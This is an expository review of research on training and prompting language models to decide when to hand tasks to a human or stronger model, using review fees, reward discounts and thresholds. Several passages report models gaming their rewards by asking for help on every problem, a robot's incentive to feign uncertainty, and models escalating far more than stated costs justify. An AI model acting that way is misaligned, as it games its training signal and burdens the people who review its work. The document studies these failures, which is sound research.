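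People can also fail to notice when a system gets worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds with an AI's advice. Over four blocks, the researchers cut the AI's accuracy from 90% to zero. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%, and only 12.5% reported noticing the decline. Half of the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the advice. This didn't help overall, although that group's unassisted accuracy stayed steady.

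In the first block, the participants scored 81%, below the AI's 90%. If h is lower than p, a review makes the result worse, so even a free one is a mistake. However, the participants judged every recording, while a lawyer would see only the drafts that the model flagged.

If a developer treats every corrected summary as correct, the fee λ has to account for the lawyer's errors. The model's reward for a handoff is 1 − λ, while the handoff is worth h − c to the firm. A fee of c + (1 − h) makes the two equal and so gives the right threshold for handing off. With h = 0.8 and c = 0.2, the developer should charge 0.4.

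For these reasons, the right fee keeps changing, but training with a single fee builds one threshold into the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes this limitation in a similar setup, where a model may decline to answer and loses a fixed amount for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, the model learns to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and a penalty of 9 raises that threshold to 90%. If a model reports its confidence accurately, the firm can instead adjust the threshold directly when the queue grows.

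### A fixed fee compared with a measure of uncertainty

Singi, He and colleagues (2023) compared these two approaches in an early robotics experiment, *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated agents to reach a goal on small grids with obstacles and traps. On two of the three maps, the floor was slippery, so the agent moved in its chosen direction 45% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. It could call a simulated expert, whose moves never slipped.

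One agent could call the expert during training and received a fixed penalty for each call. Singi and colleagues trained versions of it with many different penalties, so that some called often and others rarely. Their own method, HULA, used no expert during training. The agent learned the average return from each position and the average squared return, which together give the variance, a measure of how widely the returns differ. After training, it called the expert wherever the variance exceeded a cut-off. Changing the cut-off changed the number of calls without retraining.

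On a map with traps, the two methods did about equally well for the same number of calls. On a map with a risky shortcut, the penalised agent moved towards places where it would call for help, while HULA steered around uncertain places. The researchers left the penalty out of the final scores and compared agents by the number of calls. The penalised agent earned the higher return, so moving towards help was a good strategy for the task. Its behaviour still shows that access to an expert can change how an agent approaches a task as well as when it asks for help.

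On the same map, the penalised agent never learned to finish the task with two expert calls, at any penalty the researchers tried. They suggest that a high penalty distorted the reward and interfered with learning. Another possible explanation is that two calls were never the best choice at any penalty. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 with no calls, 0.55 with two and 0.9 with four, before penalties. If the penalty per call is below 0.1, making four calls is best, and if it is higher, making no calls is best. A firm whose lawyers can handle a fixed number of reviews could similarly struggle to find a fee that produces that number.

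HULA did better on a third map, where the agent could see only the five-by-five patch of grid around it and often couldn't tell where it was. HULA outperformed the penalised agent there when both had three to eight calls, and the two did about equally well with more.

The penalised agent also needed far more help during training. On the slippery maps, each version made about 70,000 expert calls. A call returned a single move from a program, so it cost almost nothing. At *GDPval*'s average of $86 per professional review, the same number of reviews would cost about $6 million.

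HULA trains without an expert, so its reward can't include credit for the expert's work, and it has no incentive to offload. But variance is a poor way to decide which contracts need a lawyer. If a summary earns 1 when correct and 0 when wrong, its reward has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the summary is correct. The variance is 0.09 both for a careful summary of an easy contract, which is right 90% of the time, and for a careless summary of a hard one, which is right 10% of the time. A variance cut-off would treat the two summaries the same way, although only the summary of the hard contract needs review.

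More recently, researchers have tried to predict whether help will be useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained an exploring robot to decide when to alert a human operator. The robot earns 1 point for each step of progress, and more than 6 for an alert followed by help and then progress. It loses 1 point for an alert if the help achieves nothing, or if nobody responds and it makes progress anyway.

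In theory, this reward encourages the robot to feign uncertainty, because a robot that could manage alone earns much more if it asks for help before making progress. In simulations and a study with a physical robot, however, the trained policy reduced unnecessary alerts. The robot learned from records of 134 simulated missions, using a method that lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records. That may have kept it from learning to ask for help it didn't need.

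## Setting the fee when training language models

In the language-model experiments on fees, a small model again gets help from a stronger model, not a person, usually on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The stronger model is cheap and doesn't tire, but its task differs somewhat from a lawyer's. In the training loop that Fang and colleagues built, the helper isn't given the small model's draft and answers the question from scratch, so h can't depend on the draft's quality. They also store each answer and reuse it when the small model requests help with the same question again. Such experiments can show how a training algorithm responds to a fee, but they provide little evidence about h or c for human experts.

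### A discount on assisted answers

Fang and colleagues give the small model a reward of 1 for answering correctly on its own and a smaller reward, α, for asking for help when the helper answers correctly. All other outcomes earn 0. The helper is DeepSeek-R1, which solves 98.4% of the problems in their main test set of competition mathematics. During testing, the small model can get help on at most 30% of problems. If it asks for help on more, it has to solve those problems itself.

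An assisted success earns full credit when α is 1 and no more than a wrong answer when α is 0. The researchers tried a range of values on two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. At α = 0, the models gained little from the helper because calling it could not raise their reward. At α = 1, they called the helper on every problem, and overall accuracy stayed at around 30%.

DeepSeek-R1 alone would produce almost all of that 30% by answering the problems allowed under the cap. The small models must therefore have solved almost none of the remaining 70%, although the same models solved 56% and 51% of all the problems when trained without a helper. Fang and colleagues conclude that full credit destroyed the models' ability to reason, but accuracy alone can't show whether the models lost that ability or kept asking for help instead of answering.

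With the same problems and the same helper, values of α between 0.25 and 0.45 worked well for the Qwen model, and values between 0.55 and 0.70 worked well for the Llama model. A value tuned for Qwen would therefore have been too low for Llama. Fang and colleagues suggest trying a few widely spaced values and stopping any run that collapses early, as runs with bad values usually do. This is practical when the helper is a program, but if the helper were a lawyer, each failed run would use up paid reviews.

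With a suitable α, the small Qwen model and its helper together solved 80.4% of the problems. Sending a random 30% of problems to the helper gave 67.2%, and having a separately trained classifier choose which to send gave 70.9%. The Qwen model had evidently learned something about which problems it couldn't solve.

### Comparing a discount with a fee

A discount on assisted success is not quite the same as a fee for each request. Under the discount, a handoff earns αh on average, so the model gains from handing off when

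p < αh.

If the helper is always right, α = 0.8 gives the same threshold as a fee of 0.2. If the helper sometimes fails, the discount penalizes requests less than the fee does, because it has no effect when a request ends in a wrong answer. Setting α to 1 − c then puts the threshold at h − ch instead of h − c, which is too high by c(1 − h).

With c at 0.2, the discount raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 for the patent licence, which the lawyer gets right half the time. The model then hands off drafts with p between 0.3 and 0.4, although the firm would do better if the model kept them. If neither the model nor the lawyer has any chance of getting a contract right, the model loses no reward by requesting review under the discount, but the firm still pays for the lawyer's time.

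This matters little in Fang and colleagues' main experiments because DeepSeek-R1 is so accurate. With h at 0.984 and c at 0.2, the threshold would be off by only about 0.003. On MinervaMath, a harder set on which DeepSeek-R1 scores 80.9%, it would be off by about 0.04. A fee for each request is safer with human experts who often fail on the hardest cases.

### Deriving the fee from a review budget

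The values of α that worked best correspond to fees of roughly 0.55 to 0.75 for the Qwen model and 0.30 to 0.45 for the Llama model. These fees are high for a call to another model and make more sense as a way to ration a limited supply of help.

Suppose the lawyer can review at most a share B of the contracts. The firm wants the highest average value it can get within that limit. The standard method is to put a price μ on the limit and maximise

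average value − μ × (handoff rate − B).

The quantity μ is called a Lagrange multiplier. The term μB doesn't depend on what the model does, so it doesn't affect the best policy. For each contract, the model therefore chooses between p for keeping the draft and h − μ for handing it off, exactly as if the developer had charged a review fee of μ.

The fee should equal the value of one more review. Suppose h = 1, p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the lawyer has time for 30% of the contracts. The best use of that time is to review every draft with p below 0.3. One more review would raise the chance of a correct summary from 0.3 to 1, so μ is 0.7. If the lawyer had time to spare, μ would be 0.

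So far, reviews within the budget have been free. If each one also costs c, the firm has to subtract c from the value of one more review, and the full fee becomes

λ = c + μ.

With a review cost c of 0.2 and a 30% budget, one more review would gain 0.7 − 0.2 after its cost, so μ is 0.5 and the fee λ is still 0.7. If the lawyer can handle 80% or more of the contracts, μ is 0 and λ falls to 0.2. The fee shouldn't be lower than the review cost, though a tight budget can push it higher.

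Fang and colleagues justify their reward with the same derivation. That derivation gives a flat deduction for every request, but the reward they use makes a deduction only for requests that succeed.

A fee can't always produce the handoff rate that fits the budget. Suppose half the contracts in the running example are hard and the lawyer can review 30% of the total. As the fee passes 0.65, the handoff rate drops from 50% straight to zero. At exactly 0.65, the model earns the same whether or not it hands off a hard contract, so the fee doesn't determine how many it hands off. A firm whose contracts vary more smoothly in difficulty would have less trouble reaching its target rate.

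### How the optimiser can cancel the fee

The developer puts the fee in the reward, but the optimiser transforms the reward before updating the model. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular method for training language models, compares a group of responses to the same prompt. Both GRPO and Fang and colleagues' method subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward, but GRPO then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. This gives the response's advantage, which determines how strongly the update encourages or discourages that response.

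Suppose one response in a group of eight succeeds and the other seven earn 0. The successful response earns 1 if it was unaided, or 0.25 if it came from the helper.

| The only success in the group | Reward | Advantage after subtracting the average | Advantage after also dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 1 | 0.875 | 2.65 |
| Assisted | 0.25 | 0.219 | 2.65 |

Cutting the reward to a quarter also cuts the spread to a quarter, so dividing by the spread cancels the discount. In any group with only two different rewards, the advantages likewise depend on which reward is higher and how many responses earned it, but not on the size of the gap.

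The fee therefore has no effect on a prompt where every success came from the helper. GRPO reinforces asking there just as strongly at α = 0.01 as at α = 1. If one response succeeds alone, one succeeds with help and six fail, the group has three different rewards, so the fee does affect the advantages. At α = 0.25, the unaided success gets an advantage of 2.56 and the assisted one gets 0.28.

Dividing by the spread can also magnify a fee. If seven responses succeed alone and one succeeds with help at a fee of 0.01, the assisted response gets an advantage of −2.65. Under GRPO, even a tiny fee therefore strongly discourages asking for help on easy prompts. If the model never solves a prompt alone, a huge fee still does not discourage asking.

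Fang and colleagues saw the damaging case when they set α to 0.25 and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The handoff rate rose to 100% and the average reward settled at 0.25, although an unaided success would have earned four times as much. They think this happened because asking for help is easier to learn than solving the puzzles, and because GRPO treats the two kinds of success as equally good when they occur in separate groups.

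The problem is also self-reinforcing, because the more often the model asks for help, the fewer unaided attempts it makes and the less often the fee has any effect. For a hard contract on which careless drafts are right 10% of the time, a group of eight responses includes at least one correct unaided draft 57% of the time if none ask for help, 34% if four ask, and 10% if seven ask.

In a group where seven responses succeed with help and the one unaided attempt fails, GRPO gives the failure an advantage of −2.65 because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting only the average gives −0.219, about a twelfth as much. GRPO therefore discourages unaided attempts especially strongly when only a few remain. Once all eight responses ask for help and the helper is right, they earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

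In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) find the same distortion in problems without a helper. They study training with several penalties, each with its own multiplier, and prove that if the developer combines the reward and penalties before dividing by the spread, changing one multiplier also changes the effective weights of the reward and the other penalties. They fix this by standardising the reward and each penalty separately, then combining them.

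When a group's only success is assisted and no other response requests help, this method gives that response's correctness and its request a value of 2.65 each. A fee of 0.75 then leaves the response with an advantage of 0.66, so the fee has an effect again. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't preserve the original objective exactly. The group's spread still affects how much a request lowers the advantage.

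In their simulated driving test, standardising separately raised the rate at which the vehicle stayed on the drivable area from 88.7% to 92.8% in real scenes. In a test on school mathematics, they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for short answers and treated correctness as a constraint, and the share of correct answers rose from 73.1% to 88.7%. Neither experiment involved requests for help, but both suggest that the problem affects penalties under GRPO in general.

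The fee can be too high even when the optimiser preserves it. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) trained small models to query outside models at cost penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. It reports that the models learned to make several queries in a row at every setting, and that the lowest penalty led to greater use of expensive helpers. It also warns that a very large penalty can make training discourage some assisted successes by bringing their reward below the group's average.

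### Keeping unaided attempts in the training data

Fang and colleagues avoid the cancellation by skipping the division, but that alone doesn't control the handoff rate. Dr. GRPO, one of their comparison methods, also skips the division. Trained with the same discounted rewards, it settled at about 60% handoffs, twice the cap.

They argue that Dr. GRPO favours long requests for help because it adds up the advantage over every token, the short pieces of text a model writes one at a time. This argument is unconvincing because their own update also adds up a contribution from every token. If training uses each batch of responses only once, the two updates differ only by a constant factor. The difference in results is more likely due to prompt filtering, which they use and the comparison method doesn't.

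Prompt filtering controls which problems the model learns from. In each batch, the researchers train on every problem that the model answered correctly without help at least once. They also add some problems that only the helper solved, up to 30% of the total, and discard the problems that neither solved.

The filter is meant to break a feedback loop in which the model increasingly asks for help instead of trying. Early in training, a small model fails on most problems, so asking for help earns more reward than trying, even with a fee. Each update then makes the model ask more often, including on problems it could have solved after a few attempts. With fewer attempts, those problems also end up with no unaided success, which makes them indistinguishable from problems that are too hard for the model. The filter guarantees that at least 70% of the problems in each update include an unaided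 success for training to reinforce.

Removing the filter lowered accuracy in every combination of model and task that Fang and colleagues tested, and the larger Llama model's accuracy swung widely during training. These results probably exaggerate the loss of skill. The test rejects requests beyond the cap, so a model that exceeds it scores badly even if it could have solved the problems.

The filter's limit also controls the handoff rate. When the researchers raised it from 20% to 50%, the Qwen model handed off 54% of test problems instead of 21%, and overall accuracy rose from 74% to 91%. A developer might therefore find it easier to set a target for the training data than to search for the right α.

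But the filter can't fix a model that has already collapsed. If no response contains an unaided success, there are no problems of the first kind, and the limit on the second kind, which is a fraction of that number, is also zero. Fang and colleagues suggest sampling more responses to each problem, which helps only if the model still attempts some of them. The filter also requires a grade for every unaided answer. A program can grade mathematics, but a firm would need a lawyer or a reliable automatic grader for contracts.

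### Adjusting the fee during training

*Joint Continual Learning of Local Language Models and Cloud Offloading Decisions* proposes a method called DA-GRPO that adjusts the fee automatically to reach a target handoff rate. After each update, it sets

new fee = old fee + 0.01 × (handoff rate − target),

and replaces any negative result with zero. If the target is 30% and the model hands off 50% of problems, the fee rises by 0.002 per update, or by 0.1 after 50 updates at that rate. When the model asks too seldom, the fee falls. If the fee settles at any positive value, the average handoff rate has to equal the target. The proof assumes that the model has time to adapt to each fee before the fee changes again.

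This fee applies to every request, including those on which the helper fails. DA-GRPO calculates one advantage for correctness and another for using help, then subtracts the second, multiplied by the fee, from the first. Because it calculates each advantage by subtracting only an average, the result is the same as deducting the fee from the reward at the start. The fee differs from an ordinary one in that it adjusts automatically.

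The paper's experiments train each small model on one group of tasks and then on another, to see how much it forgets. The table gives accuracy on mathematics or code, with the helper available, after training on the first group and after training on the second. The target handoff rate was 30% for mathematics and 50% for code.

| Small model and first task | GRPO, fixed discount | Fang and colleagues' method | DA-GRPO |
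|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 73.5%, then 59.8% | 78.1%, then 68.5% | 84.5%, then 75.5% |
| Llama, mathematics | 61.9%, then 53.4% | 77.4%, then 69.9% | 80.7%, then 74.8% |
| Qwen, code | 70.4%, then 54.2% | 82.2%, then 66.6% | 84.8%, then 72.8% |
| Llama, code | 60.8%, then 48.9% | 71.6%, then 58.9% | 74.4%, then 62.3% |

DA-GRPO did best in every row, even though the researchers had tuned the other methods' fixed reward for each task. The paper attributes the improvement to better choices about which problems to hand off, not to greater skill in the small model. Its accuracy figures for problems solved without help can't show whether skill improved, because each method kept a different set of problems.

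The search for fixed rewards also shows why automatic adjustment is convenient. Reaching the target handoff rates required a reward for assisted success of 0.2 in mathematics (30% target), 0.05 in code (50%) and 0.4 in general question answering (20%). Code needed the smallest reward even though it had the highest target, probably because the small models solved so few coding problems alone that even a small reward for asking led them to ask often.

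With DA-GRPO, the fee reached a similar level from different starting values, but that level differed between the Qwen and Llama models. The fee tended to rise early in training, when the models were weak and handed off many cases, and then fall as they improved. How fast the fee adjusts still needs tuning. It moved too slowly to reach the target reliably at a tenth of the usual speed or less, while at three times the usual speed or more it overshot and the handoff rate began to swing.

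Holding the handoff rate at a target could cause a different problem for the contract firm. Suppose the lawyer can review 30% of contracts, and the model improves until only 10% of its drafts have p below 0.8. The firm now wants only that 10% reviewed, but the rule keeps cutting the fee because the handoff rate is below target. The fee may fall to zero, which brings back the unnecessary handoffs that occur under full credit. Since λ = c + μ, the firm should let the fee rise when the lawyer is overloaded but never let it fall below the review cost. DA-GRPO can use zero as its minimum because it treats help within the budget as free.

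### Paying a bonus for independence

A developer can also widen the gap between the rewards for unaided and assisted success by raising the reward for unaided success. *RelayLLM* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small model that asks for help in the middle of an answer. The small model writes a command requesting a number of tokens, the helper continues the text for that many, and the small model then resumes. In the main experiments, the small models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and the helper had 8 billion.

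Their simpler reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the share of tokens the helper wrote. The more complex one depends on how all eight responses to the problem turned out.

| Results in the group | Reward for an unaided response | Reward for a response with help |
|---|---|---|
| At least one unaided success | 1.5 if right, 0 if wrong | 1 less the helper's share if right, 0 if wrong |
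| Successes only with help | −1 | 1 less the helper's share if right |
| No successes | 0 | The helper's share |

With the elaborate reward, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.5% on six sets of mathematics problems, and the helper wrote only 1.07% of the tokens. The model scored 44.1% when trained by GRPO without a helper, and the helper itself scored 54.1%. When Huang and colleagues cut the reward for an unaided success from 1.5 to 1, the helper's share of the tokens almost quadrupled to 4.10%, while accuracy slipped to 49.3%.

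If the helper writes 1% of a response, the deduction is only 0.01, so without the bonus the reward in the first row is close to full credit. This can't fully explain why the elaborate reward needs a bonus, because the simpler reward has the same small deduction and no bonus, yet it kept the helper's share down to 0.43%, with an accuracy of 49.3%. The elaborate reward needs a bonus largely because its other two rows push the model towards asking for help. A deduction of 0.01 may have been enough in the simpler version partly because GRPO magnifies small differences on easy problems.

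The bottom row of the table is odd because it rewards the model more for a wrong answer if the helper wrote more of it. A firm that copied this row would reward its model for sending the lawyer contracts that the lawyer can't get right. The reward is meant to encourage the model to explore asking for help on hard problems, and it seems to work. Without it, average accuracy fell to 47.6%. To limit wasted help, the researchers first removed problems that the helper solved in fewer than half of its attempts. When they left those problems in, the helper's share tripled to 3.30% and accuracy fell slightly.

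In *Learning to Ask*, Kim, Li and Lee (2026) replace the fee with a direct measurement of whether the model needs help. Before training, they have a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each problem 16 times with no helper. They label a problem as needing help if the model solves it 12 times or fewer. The first stage of training rewards the model for asking on those problems and for not asking on the others. With a perfect helper, a fee of 0.25 would produce roughly the same threshold.

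This reward gives the model no credit for the helper's work. A careless draft doesn't make asking more rewarding, because the researchers measured the success rate beforehand. In a later stage, Kim and colleagues also reward correct final answers, but they weight that reward only lightly for the text written before the request. They warn that rewarding the whole response for correctness alone can lead the model to ask too often.

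The trained model asked for help on about 20% of problems in an easier mathematics set and 85% in a hard one. Before training, it had asked less often on harder problems. But the labels are noisy near the cut-off. A problem the model solves 80% of the time would still get 12 or fewer successes in about 40% of 16-attempt tests. The labels also become outdated as the model improves, and updating them means grading another 16 attempts at every problem.

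### Effort before a request

A fee can produce a sensible handoff rate without giving the model an incentive to work on the problems it hands off. Fang and colleagues found that their Llama model wrote shorter responses when it asked for help. On the main mathematics set, its responses averaged 109 tokens when it asked and 327 when it answered alone. Across five sets, the averages were 205 and 430.

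Shorter responses could mean the model had learned to give up early. But a request also shortens a response because the model doesn't write out the rest of the solution, and stopping early is sensible on a problem it can't solve. To test whether the model was just reacting to how hard a problem looked, the researchers examined 1,607 requests by the Qwen model. The model wrote an average of 185 words before making a request, in about five numbered steps. Only six requests (0.37%) came within the first 30 words.

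This evidence is weaker because the prompt included instructions to reason in numbered steps and to ask for help if the problem wasn't solved after six, so the model may have been following instructions. A numbered step also doesn't always involve much work. In one example from Fang and colleagues, the model copies out an inequality, says in two more steps that it will solve the left part and then the right part, and asks for help without solving either.

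Their reward also doesn't penalise longer responses, so k is close to zero and the model has little to gain by skipping the work. A developer who penalised length might see much shorter attempts. The word counts show that the model doesn't ask immediately, but they don't measure the quality of its unfinished drafts.

Huang and colleagues tested this more directly by blocking the command that calls the helper. They divided their six problem sets into four easier and two harder ones.

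| Training of the 1.7-billion-parameter model | Easier sets, help on | Easier sets, help off | Harder sets, help on | Harder sets, help off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a helper | – | 59.5% | – | 13.2% |
| Simpler reward | 66.0% | 61.1% | 15.8% | 13.1% |
| Elaborate reward | 66.8% | 60.3% | 15.0% | 11.9% |

On the easier sets, both models trained with help did slightly better when working without it than the model that had never had help. On the harder sets, the model trained with the simpler reward matched the one that had never had help, while the model trained with the elaborate reward, which had used more help, scored 1.25 points lower. One would expect this pattern if a model stops learning to solve the problems it hands off, but the evidence is weak. The harder sets contain 60 problems from two years of a mathematics competition, so the gap is less than one problem, averaged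 over 32 attempts at each.

Blocking the command may also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to skill. When Huang and colleagues replaced the usual helper with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, the 1.7-billion-parameter model still did better than with no helper. A helper that weak can add little skill, so part of the drop from blocking the command probably comes from stopping the model at a point where it was trained to receive a helper's text.

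## Whether language models respond to a stated price for help

The fees described so far are applied during training, and the finished model is never shown them. A price can also be stated in the model's prompt. For example, the contract firm could write that each review costs a fifth of what a correct summary is worth. If the firm bought a finished model and can't retrain it, it can set a price only this way.

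A price for help stated in the instructions can be raised when the lawyer's queue is long, unlike a fee fixed during training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that benchmarks should state their confidence targets in the instructions, because developers would otherwise struggle to agree on the right threshold. But a deployed model loses no reward when it asks for too much help, so a stated price changes its behaviour only if earlier training taught it to act on stated prices.

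### Asking at a guaranteed loss

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each model saw 2,291 multiple-choice questions and could either answer or consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0, whether it came from the model or the expert. Consulting the expert subtracted a fixed amount from the score, plus an amount for waiting.

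The prompt stated these costs and the hypothetical expert's accuracy, which was 60%, 80% or 95%. Combining the three accuracy levels with three fixed fees and six waiting charges gave 54 sets of terms for every question. The model replied with a single digit, 1 to 4 to choose an answer or 5 to ask for help.

To judge the model's choices, the researchers estimated p, its chance of being right alone. They used the probability the model assigned to its preferred answer under a separate prompt that mentioned no expert, rescaled to match actual success rates on 1,000 other questions. Under the flat-fee rule, a model should ask for help when p < h − λ, where h is the expert's accuracy and λ is the fixed fee plus the waiting charge. If the expert is 80% accurate and λ is 0.1, the model should ask whenever its own chance of being right is below 70%.

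At the highest waiting charge, 1.5 points, a model should always answer on its own, whatever the value of p. Even a correct answer from the expert leaves it with at most −0.5 points, while a wrong answer of its own leaves it with 0. All seven models still asked for help, at rates from 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

The researchers picked models that asked between 5% and 95% of the time when an 80% accurate expert was free, so the sample excludes models that hardly ever ask. In a broader comparison of 46 models from nine developers, 28 asked on clearly more than 5% of questions at the 1.5-point charge, and 16 asked on clearly more than half, so the problem is common but not universal. Some models faced only 100 questions at each charge, and the reply format varied, so small differences between models mean little.

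Raising the waiting charge from 0 to 0.1 should have cut asking by 10.1 to 15.6 percentage points, but in four of the seven models it raised asking by 12.0 to 14.4 points. The extra wording may be responsible, because five of the seven models also asked more often, by as much as 23 points, when the prompt merely added that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points deducted. Perhaps any further mention of the expert makes a model more likely to ask for help.

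The expert's accuracy also had little effect on how often the models asked for help. When help was free, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42.0 to 72.4 points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

The models asked for help more often when they were less confident. With no waiting charge, they asked on 38.3% to 97.9% of the questions in their least confident tenth and on 0% to 52.0% of those in their most confident tenth. So they could partly identify the questions they might get wrong, but they rarely weighed that risk against what the expert offered and the price of asking.

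### Excess asking is not feigned uncertainty

These models asked far too often, as a model trained under full credit would, but the experiment did not train them to do so, since their choices earned no reward and changed no weights. Asking didn't save effort either, because a 5 takes as long to write as a 2. Their developers may have rewarded asking in earlier training, but You and colleagues had no way to check.

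The experiment can't show feigned uncertainty either, because the models never reported how confident they were during the main task. The researchers inferred confidence from answer probabilities, and a model could ask for help on a question while assigning a high probability to its own answer.

Models may ask for help more than they need to even before training, which makes learned feigning harder to identify. A model that asks on half of its easy contracts after training under full credit might have asked that often beforehand. To show that the reward taught it to feign uncertainty, an experimenter would need its confidence reports from before and after training, and its success rate without help at both points. Training a second model under a different credit rule would show whether the credit was responsible. Fang and colleagues compared different rewards for assisted answers, so their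 test had some of these elements, but it tracked requests for help, not reports of confidence.

### Following a threshold and working one out

When help has a stated price, a model must do some arithmetic to choose between asking and answering. You et al. tested this arithmetic separately, giving models only the numbers and no questions to answer. All seven models picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. Given their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the price of help, they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, while always asking or always answering would have scored 50%. Supplying the expected score of both actions raised this to between 83.4% and 99.7%.

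In a test of three models, adding the same information to real science questions, as a table of expected scores, lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points. Unrelated text of the same length lowered accuracy much less, so prompt length wasn't the main cause.

Models do better when the prompt states a confidence threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told four models to answer only if they were more than a certain percentage confident, and otherwise to seek advice from an all-knowing model. The models sought advice more often as the threshold rose, and more often on questions where their measured confidence was low.

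The researchers also altered the internal activity associated with confidence in one of the four models, Gemma 3 27B. In this test, the model could either answer or abstain. It abstained on 66.5% of questions at the lowest setting and 7.0% at the highest, which is good evidence that an internal signal of confidence drives the decision.

Gemma's behavior still depended on how the prompt was worded. With the prompt that worked for the other three models, Gemma sought advice less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma seek advice every time at a threshold of 100%.

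The contract firm might therefore calculate the threshold itself and write "request review if you are less than 80% sure" instead of stating that a review costs 0.2. This may not be enough, because when You and colleagues gave their seven models the expected score for consulting the expert, which is the correct threshold, all seven still asked more often after the first small charge. However, that prompt didn't tell the models to compare the score with their own confidence.

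Another possible remedy is to let the model reason first, which You and colleagues prevented in their main experiments. In *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), models predicted outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, then either acted on the prediction or escalated it to a person, who was again hypothetical. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for similar cases as an estimate of p. Some prompts added that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, so the model should escalate whenever p was below 75%. The table gives the share of decisions that followed the 75% rule.

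| Prompt and setting | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No price, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Price only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Price and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The stated price had almost no effect on Qwen unless its reasoning was switched on. The runs with reasoning used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, but a 17-point gain is probably too large to be noise.

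DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also estimated the threshold that eight models used when the prompt stated no price. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when accuracy was 53%. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the estimate was above 100%, so they would escalate most cases even if their predictions were always right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold, so a firm that switches models could sharply raise or lower its lawyer's workload without changing the prompt.

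Models can ignore a stated penalty for errors by answering when they should abstain. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong one carried a stated penalty of up to 100 points. At the top penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the models almost never abstained, even at high penalties. Some of them reasoned before answering, so reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. Models might hand a question to an expert more readily than they abstain, though, because abstaining leaves it unanswered.

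### Training a model to act on the price

Developers can combine the two kinds of price by varying the stated terms across training examples and rewarding the model for choosing well under each set of terms. You et al. did this with three small models and three training methods. They measured regret, the average number of points lost per question by not taking the better option. On new questions with similar terms, regret fell by 59% to 87%, from at least 0.100 points to at most 0.041.

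Their controls suggest that much of this improvement didn't come from using the stated price. In one control, the researchers gave the model terms in the prompt that didn't match those used to calculate the reward, so the stated price was useless. Regret for Qwen3-4B still fell by 56%, compared with 80% when the same method used matching terms. The control model had probably learned to ask less often. When the researchers moved the charge from asking to answering, which made asking the better choice more often, the control model's regret rose above that of the untrained model.

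The trained models also became less consistent. You et al. gave them sets of three prompts with different accuracies and costs but the same expected score for asking, so a consistent model would make the same choice each time. The choices differed in 5% to 10% of sets before training and 11% to 31% afterwards. A model can be perfectly consistent by ignoring the terms, so this increase isn't necessarily a failure. The control with the mismatched terms was inconsistent in less than 1% of sets. Some inconsistency is probably unavoidable in a model that has started to respond to accuracy and cost but doesn't yet balance them correctly.

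DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got much cleaner results by training Qwen3.5-9B to copy worked examples of the calculation. The examples took the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the relative cost of an error, and escalated if the result was more than 1. The trained model made the right choice almost every time, even on a task left out of training.

But it depended on having the accuracy in the prompt. Without that figure, the model guessed one, usually between 75% and 85%, and its share of right decisions fell to about 84%. When errors cost four times as much as escalations, the share was 48% to 68%. The training had taught the model to use p but not to estimate it, and the contract firm would have no figure to put in the prompt for a new contract.

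### Letting an outside rule decide

A firm can avoid the problem by taking the decision away from the model. In another experiment by You and colleagues, eight models either answered each of 2,000 trivia questions themselves or consulted a real expert model, Qwen3-32B, which was right about 64% of the time. The researchers kept the answers fixed and let a simple program choose between them by comparing the model's confidence with the expert's accuracy minus the price of consulting it. The program's choices earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own.

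The average covers waiting charges as high as 1.5 points, at which every needless request loses many points, so a firm with moderate review costs should expect a smaller gain. Confidence on individual questions added nothing, since a program that used only each model's overall accuracy, and so made the same choice for every question under given terms, did just as well. The gain came from applying the price correctly rather than from identifying the hard questions.

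Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit for abstention. With penalties of 10 or more, applying the correct threshold to models' reported confidence raised the average score of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam.

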